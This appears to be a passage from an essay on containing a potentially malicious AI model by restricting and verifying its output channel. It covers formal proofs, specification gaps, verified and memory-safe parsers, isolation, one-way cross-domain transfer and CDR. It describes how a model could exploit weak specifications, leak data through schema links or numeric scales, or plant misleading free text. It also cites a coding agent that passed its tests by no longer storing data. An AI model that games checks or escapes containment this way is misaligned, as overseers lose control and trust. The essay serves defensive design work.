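The idea is at least as old as proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996. Their example was an operating system that runs short programs from strangers to sort network traffic. The system publishes a safety rule, such as that a program may read only the network message and a small working area. Whoever sends a program attaches a proof that it obeys the rule, and the system checks the proof before running it. Checking a proof is mechanical even though finding one can be very hard, and the check doesn't depend on trusting the sender or on how the sender found the proof.

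Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies this argument to language models. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Because the checker is a small program that people have verified, Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past it.

A specification can also be much shorter than the program. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean. One of its essential requirements, that compressing and then decompressing any data must return exactly the original, fits in one sentence. A reviewer can understand this requirement without reading the compression code.

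In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which extends the approach from software to the world. It combines a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then prove that the AI stays within the specification, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the heating system, the world model would predict room temperatures from the weather and the boiler's settings, and the specification might forbid any occupied room from falling below 18 degrees. The proof would cover a broken window only if the world model included that possibility.

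Recent work on ordinary software gives the proposals some support. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. The proofs show that the libraries, when compiled for one type of processor, make no memory errors on inputs of up to 64 megabytes. Such a proof would be valuable for the program that reads a data-only channel, since it addresses the third premise. It does not show what a program is for, because malicious software can also be free of memory errors.

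### What if the specification is wrong?

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification of a sorted list requires only that the items be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The lean-zip requirement has the same gap on its own, because a program that leaves the data unchanged also returns the original. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed its tests.

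Mistakes that make a specification too strict are easier to catch than mistakes that make it too weak. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zero, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so attempts to prove it would fail and reveal the mistake. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so the mistake would not show up as a failed proof.

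Weak specifications are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found a more extreme case when they reproduced an earlier method for generating verified programs. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the results on a set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their output. The verifier had checked, for example, that the programs would end, but not that they gave the right answer. The earlier method did not require such conditions, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the way researchers report success. Their own system requires each program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs on two sets of tasks still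 failed hidden tests.

Even a careful specification leaves things out. In five of the solutions that Ye and colleagues examined, an agent had replaced a complicated method with a simpler one that was easier to verify but less efficient. The specifications allowed this because they didn't cover speed, although a slow answer can be as bad as a wrong one in a safety-critical system.

Some requirements can't be expressed directly in the chosen specification language. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes this point about TLA+, a language for designing complex systems. A TLA+ formula describes one run of a system at a time, for instance that two traffic lights are never green together. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on comparing runs with different secrets, so a formula about a single run can't express it directly. Leaks are one of the main things a containment system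 has to check for.

Ye and colleagues built an audit that accepts a formal proof that a specification is impossible to meet, and it found errors that human reviewers had missed. But they acknowledge that the audit cannot ensure that a specification is correct or complete. Fuchs had already argued in 1992 that no formal method can compare a specification with what people informally want, so people have to inspect the specification, reason about it and try it out. The two can easily differ, as they do in his own example. His list of Hamming numbers begins with 2, although the definition also admits 1, which has no prime factors and therefore no forbidden ones. Running the specification reveals the difference only to someone who knows what to expect.

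Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications. They work for a company that sells verification, but the evidence above supports their conclusion. Who writes the specification matters a great deal for containment. People leave things out by accident, and other people may notice, but a model with harmful aims can choose what to leave out and may know better than the reviewers how the builder will handle the gap.

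The checker also needs protection. Xena mentions a bug in Lean's own checker that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts no false proof. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete in Ye and colleagues' tests, the grader rejected its attempts at 14% because it judged them to be cheating. Even reading a proof can be risky, because compiling a Lean file can run code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of Lean, he put them in an isolated environment in case the code deleted his files. His computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores to finish.

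### Schemas that a model writes

A model may also write a schema, for instance when it designs the format of the messages that two programs will exchange. A schema only describes messages, but it can still be risky because a validator has to carry out the checks it defines, and some of those checks require a lot of computation or contact with other computers.

JSON Schema lets one schema refer to another by its web address, and some validators download the second schema automatically. The model could put secret information in the address, as it could with an image link in Markdown. Whoever controls the second schema could also change its rules after people had approved the first.

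A schema can also contain regular expressions, and a carelessly or maliciously written one can make the validator run for hours, even if the text it checks is short and harmless. A validator for untrusted schemas should therefore refuse remote references, limit the size and nesting of schemas, and stop any check that takes too long. It should also use a regular expression matcher whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

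If a language model reads the schema, the field descriptions can influence the model because they are free text, like the heating note. Developers would have to remove the descriptions or write them themselves.

These precautions protect the validator but not the channel that the schema defines. If the heating model could write its own schema, it could raise the maximum temperature to 80 degrees or add a long text field, and records that used the new limit or field would pass the check. People should write the schema of a containment channel, or let the model choose only from schemas they have already approved.

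### Files that describe physical objects

Design files for fabrication and genetic sequence listings are also specifications. They do nothing until a machine makes the object they describe, and a format check can confirm that a file is well formed without revealing whether the object is dangerous. The companies and laboratories that operate the machines therefore have to screen each order, including who placed it and why, before they make anything, and check the product before it leaves the building.

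## Which ways of building the reader have reduced the risk?

Whoever runs the program that receives a model's messages can choose how to build it. Many of the failures described so far began in a hand-written parser in C or C++, where a mistake about a length can overwrite or reveal neighbouring memory. Such mistakes can survive for decades in heavily used code. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Linux source file for reading internet packets, which was at least 20 years old when developers added a missing length check in 2019.

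### Generating the parser and proving it correct

Programmers can avoid writing the parser by hand. In line with LangSec's principle that a recogniser should match a formally defined language, Microsoft's tool EverParse generates the parser from a description of the format. It also proves that the generated code is correct. The work has three steps:

1. A programmer describes the format in a language called 3D, using published standards or existing code as a guide.
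2. EverParse turns the description into C code and checks a proof about that code.
3. The programmer puts the code into the larger application in place of the old parser.

A 3D description can compare fields with each other, which JSON Schema does poorly. If the heating record had separate day and night temperatures, the description could require the day to be at least 2 degrees warmer. EverParse would reject this rule unless the description first checked that the day temperature was no lower than the night temperature. Without that check, a day at 17 degrees and a night at 19 would give a difference of −2. In 32-bit arithmetic without negative numbers, this would become 4,294,967,294, and the record would pass.

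The proof shows that the parser stays within the memory it may use, its arithmetic never overflows, it accepts only messages that fit the description, and it never reads the same byte twice. The last property matters when the sender and the reader share memory. A sender could write 20 degrees, wait for the check, and change the value to 35 before the boiler's program reads it again. If the program reads the value only once, it acts on the value it checked.

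Microsoft uses EverParse in Hyper-V, its software for running several virtual computers on one machine. The host machine can't trust the virtual computers, and it shares memory with some of them. Swamy and colleagues replaced the hand-written parsers for nearly 100 kinds of network message with more than 22,000 lines of C, which EverParse generated from about 5,000 lines of description. Ramananandro reports in *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* that verified code now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V.

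Microsoft required the new parsers to add no more than 2% to the processing time per byte. They met this limit, and in some configurations were slightly faster than the old code because they copied the data fewer times. A separate team tested the parsers by fuzzing, which means sending a program huge numbers of unusual or malformed messages, and found no bugs in the parsing code. Several of the fuzzing tools stopped being useful because the parsers rejected all their messages. Microsoft ran these tests itself and has not published the details, but the parsers' use throughout Windows shows that the method is practical.

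The proof doesn't cover the rest of Hyper-V's network software, which acts on the messages after the parser has accepted them. It also can't show that the description is right. The descriptions for Hyper-V took about one person-year to write, so Ramananandro and colleagues have tried letting AI agents draft them. Their software generates test messages to compare the new parser with the old one, but this can't reveal a mistake that both share. Ramananandro concludes that people still have to review the descriptions.

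*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* extends the method to CBOR, a compact binary relative of JSON. It proves that under CBOR's strict rules each value has only one valid encoding, so a sender can't hide information in the formatting, as it could with spaces in a JSON text. The paper's tool, EverCDDL, checks that a schema is unambiguous and generates programs to read and write messages. The researchers had to adapt the published schemas of two industry standards before the tool could prove them unambiguous.

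The heating system's builders could use EverCDDL to generate one parser for both the checker and the boiler. The second premise, which failed at CrowdStrike, would then hold as long as they updated the checker and the boiler together.

So far, few developers use verified parsers. *Vest*, a paper on a similar tool for the programming language Rust, attributes this to earlier tools' problems with security, speed and ease of use.

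### Rewriting parsers in memory-safe languages

Programmers can rewrite a parser in a memory-safe language such as Rust without writing a formal proof. Rust prevents most memory errors because its compiler rejects code that might cause them, so the finished program loses little speed. Programmers sometimes need operations that Rust can't check, which they have to put in blocks marked "unsafe".

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google had found one such flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. The comparison favours Rust because people have had less time to find flaws in newer code, and a rate based on one case is uncertain. But even if the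 Rust code contains nine more undiscovered flaws, its rate would be about 500 times lower than that of C and C++.

That one flaw was in a program that decodes images. Google caught it before the public release, and Android's memory manager would have turned the overflow into a crash that an attacker could not exploit. Writing new code in Rust hasn't slowed Android's developers down. Their Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than their C++ changes, and they roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size.

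Chrome's developers have replaced the browser's parsers for JSON, web fonts and PNG images with Rust versions. Bawa (2026) reports in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that Chrome no longer ships with the old PNG library. Google's *Memory safety for web fonts* explains that testing the old font library was not enough because several parts of a font file depend on each other, and fuzzing rarely reaches the unusual combinations. One serious flaw took more than ten months to find.

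Most of Chrome is still written in C++. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the company fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. AI models found many of these bugs, including one that had been in the code for over 13 years. Specialists had been testing Chrome throughout that time, so a reader that has passed years of ordinary testing may still contain flaws that a capable model can find. If the contained model can obtain the reader's code, it can search for them too.

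A memory-safe parser can still return the wrong value. Wallach points out that programs base security decisions on what their parsers return, so a wrong value alone can be dangerous. A program written in a memory-safe language can also stop running, as Cloudflare's Rust software did when its file grew too long.

### Running the parser in isolation

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after taking over a parser. Apple added BlastDoor to iOS 14 in 2020 for this purpose. BlastDoor unpacks each incoming iMessage in a separate process and passes the result to the rest of the phone's software. This process has no access to the network and almost none to the phone's files. Most of its code is in Swift, a memory-safe language. Apple also made the messaging software wait longer before each restart if it keeps crashing, which slows attackers who need many attempts.

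FORCEDENTRY got around BlastDoor because the flawed image code ran outside it. Two years later, BLASTPASS also succeeded against iPhones that had BlastDoor. Isolation probably makes such attacks harder, but there seem to be no public figures on how many BlastDoor has stopped.

A separate process takes up memory and time, so a browser can't easily give one to every small library it uses. Firefox has another method, RLBox, which academic researchers developed with Mozilla, the browser's maker. It isolates a library inside the browser's own process:

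1. Developers compile the library to WebAssembly, a code format that confines a program to its own block of memory.
2. They compile the result to ordinary processor code, which keeps the same limit.
3. RLBox marks every value that comes out of the library as "tainted".
4. The compiler refuses to build the browser if its code uses a tainted value without first checking it or explicitly accepting the risk.

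The last two steps are necessary because a compromised library could return a false length and cause a memory error in the browser itself. The compiler can't tell whether a check is correct, so developers still have to write the checks correctly. In December 2021, Mozilla released Firefox 95 with five libraries isolated this way, including its spell checker and XML parser. The method is less suitable for libraries that need maximum speed or share a lot of memory with the browser.

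Isolation works especially well with a small format. If the heating system's isolated parser can return only one of the 2,600 settings, an attacker who takes complete control of it gains very little, because the model could have sent any of those settings in a valid record.

Chrome's developers follow a "Rule of Two", under which a component may have at most two of three risky properties: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. Google therefore sees Rust partly as a way to avoid the slowdown that isolation causes. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) describes the start of a move to Rust in Chrome's main process, which has high privileges. Using Rust instead of isolation makes sense for a browser, but the heating system processes only one short record a day, so it can easily use both.

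### Transform, send one way, verify

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed a pattern for importing data from an untrusted network into a trusted one. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from a company that sells equipment for this purpose, lists the main requirements. Applied to the heating record, the pattern would work like this:

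1. *Transform the data into a simple format.* On the model's side, a converter reads the JSON record and writes the three settings as five digits. The note, any repeated names and any odd spacing disappear. This protects the second premise, because five digits leave little room for two interpretations, and the fourth, because no text is left that another program could run as a command.
2. *Send it one way.* The model's network connection ends at the converter. A data diode, which has a light source on one side and only a sensor on the other, carries the digits across, and separate equipment opens a new connection to the boiler. This supports the first premise by making the checked route the only one to the boiler. It supports the third by keeping malformed network messages away from the boiler and hiding its responses from an attacker.
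3. *Verify the structure.* On the boiler's side, a simple checker, preferably built into hardware, confirms that the five digits are one of the 2,600 permitted combinations. This enforces the first premise and protects the third.
4. *Verify the meaning.* Another checker applies the rules across fields and the limits for the day's weather. This protects the fifth premise, but only against the dangers that the rules cover.

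The converter has to parse the most complicated input, so it is the part that an attacker is most likely to take over. The pattern therefore puts the converter on the untrusted side and has an independent checker verify its output. A compromised converter could still replace one valid setting with another.

A diode on its own is much weaker. In guidance on industrial control systems, NCSC (2026) and partner agencies in six other countries warn that a diode controls only the direction of the data, so a malicious file can pass through and attack the software that parses it on the other side. The agencies therefore expect hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content first. They also advise against installing one diode in each direction and relying on software on the trusted side to handle the traffic. They recommend decoding any encoded data in a field and checking the contents, because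 checking only the field's length and format would miss what is inside.

Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, a commentary by another vendor, applies this advice to an AI that controls factory equipment. The AI would request the 73% point of the safe temperature range instead of 352 °C. In the care home on a freezing day, the range is 20 to 23 degrees, so 73% would be 22.19, which rounds to 22. If the range is right, no percentage can produce an unsafe temperature. But a scale from 0 to 100 has 101 values and can carry 6.7 bits, while the four whole-degree temperatures can carry only 2. The converter should therefore round the temperature before anyone else can see the record.

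Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that new NCSC guidance in May 2026 replaced the earlier security principles with six design principles. The NCSC is also gradually replacing its original import and export patterns, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The new guidance treats the whole path of the data as a series of functions that build confidence in the data, which is compatible with the four steps above.

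NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is written for organizations that expect targeted attacks from people who can exploit unknown flaws and combine several attacks. A capable model with harmful aims would be a similar opponent. The architecture's main users so far have been defence and intelligence organizations, which publish little about the attacks they face, so the case for it depends more on its design than on measured results.

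Its main drawback is that it limits communication. The boiler can't send room temperatures to the model through the same link, so the builders would need a second path with its own controls. Tenants' notes would also have to reach people some other way.

### What came of SafeDocs?

DARPA's SafeDocs programme looked for safer subsets of existing formats, and also set out to define complicated formats precisely and generate parsers from the definitions. Its researchers worked extensively on PDF, whose standard is 984 pages long. Wallach reports that they found more than 100 ambiguities in the standard and over 600 issues in PDF software. Some of the ambiguities let two programs interpret the same document differently.

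The researchers proposed corrections to the standard and released several free tools. The Arlington PDF Model describes every type of object in PDF 2.0 in 515 tables that people and programs can read. The researchers checked it against more than a million existing files. Developers can now compare their parsers with these tables instead of relying only on their reading of the standard's prose.

Daedalus, another product of the programme, is a language for describing formats, with a tool that generates parsers from the descriptions. The researchers used it to describe the colour-profile format involved in the Android wallpaper flaw in 537 lines. That wallpaper was valid, so a correct parser would still have accepted it.

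The programme's tools can prevent many parsing flaws where developers use them, but DARPA overstated the result when it judged that the programme had met its objective and had "eliminated the primary source of preventable, parsing vulnerabilities". In July 2026 Google still named complex data parsers among the parts of Chrome with a history of many bugs. Wallach's own talk includes a later DARPA project that tested Open5GS, free software for running mobile networks. Researchers used a language model to extract the rules for messages from its code, then generated test messages and found 37 flaws in the code for two protocols. The flaws were caused by missing checks on parts of a message, such as a field's length.

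Safer subsets of PDF have not replaced the ordinary format. PDF/A, an archival version that bans JavaScript, has existed since 2005, but people still exchange ordinary PDFs and expect their software to open them. A simpler format is more likely to replace an older one when users lose little by switching, as is the case for most users of safetensors.

### Rebuilding files from their permitted parts

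Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software transforms ordinary documents by extracting the permitted parts, such as text and pictures, and building a new file from them. It leaves out scripts and anything else that isn't on the permitted list. It does this to every file rather than trying to recognize malicious ones.

Much of what is published about CDR's effectiveness comes from companies that sell it. A well-documented attack on GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code, gives independent evidence of its main weakness, which is that the program that cleans files can itself be attacked. GitLab used a program called ExifTool to remove unwanted metadata from uploaded pictures, which is a simple form of disarming. ExifTool judged a file's type by its contents, so an attacker could upload a DjVu file, a format for scanned documents, with a picture's file extension. A flaw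 in ExifTool's DjVu parser then caused it to run part of the metadata as code, which gave the attacker control of the server.

The fourth premise failed in ExifTool, the program that was supposed to make the file safe. ExifTool is written in Perl, a memory-safe language, so memory safety did not prevent the failure. GitLab released a fix in April 2021, but attackers were still breaking into unpatched servers months later.

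Everfox, which sells CDR, acknowledges that attackers may exploit flaws in how a checker handles unusual or invalid PDF data. Builders can reduce this risk by having one machine extract the content and send it in a simple, verified format to another machine, which rebuilds the file. This design makes CDR a version of the NCSC's pattern.

CDR also has to preserve the content that people want to read, so a rebuilt invoice can still contain a false account number, and a rebuilt report can still contain instructions that mislead a language model. A message hidden in the choice of words also survives. Rebuilding works much better for a heating record, because only three settings need to be preserved.

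### The measures and the five premises

The table shows how far each measure protects each premise.

| Measure | 1. Format | 2. Agreement | 3. Intended states | 4. Commands | 5. Harm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified parser | Yes, for messages it checks | Yes, if both sides use it | For the parser only | No | Only against information hidden in formatting | Writing the description, about a person-year for Hyper-V |
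| Memory-safe parser | No | No | Against most memory errors | No | No | Rewriting old code |
| Isolated parser | No | No | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No | Some speed and memory, and checks on what comes out |
| Transform, send one way, verify | Yes, on the checked route | Yes, if the format is simple enough | Largely | Largely, if no free text remains | Where the rules cover the danger | Special hardware, no free text and no replies on the same link |
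| Safer subset of a format | Makes checking easier | Removes ambiguities | Leaves less for the parser to get wrong | If it bans scripts and similar features | No | Lost features and incompatible old files |
| CDR | For the rebuilt file | Partly | Protects the reader but exposes the rebuilding software | Removes known active content | Removes some hidden data | Lost features and changes to the document |
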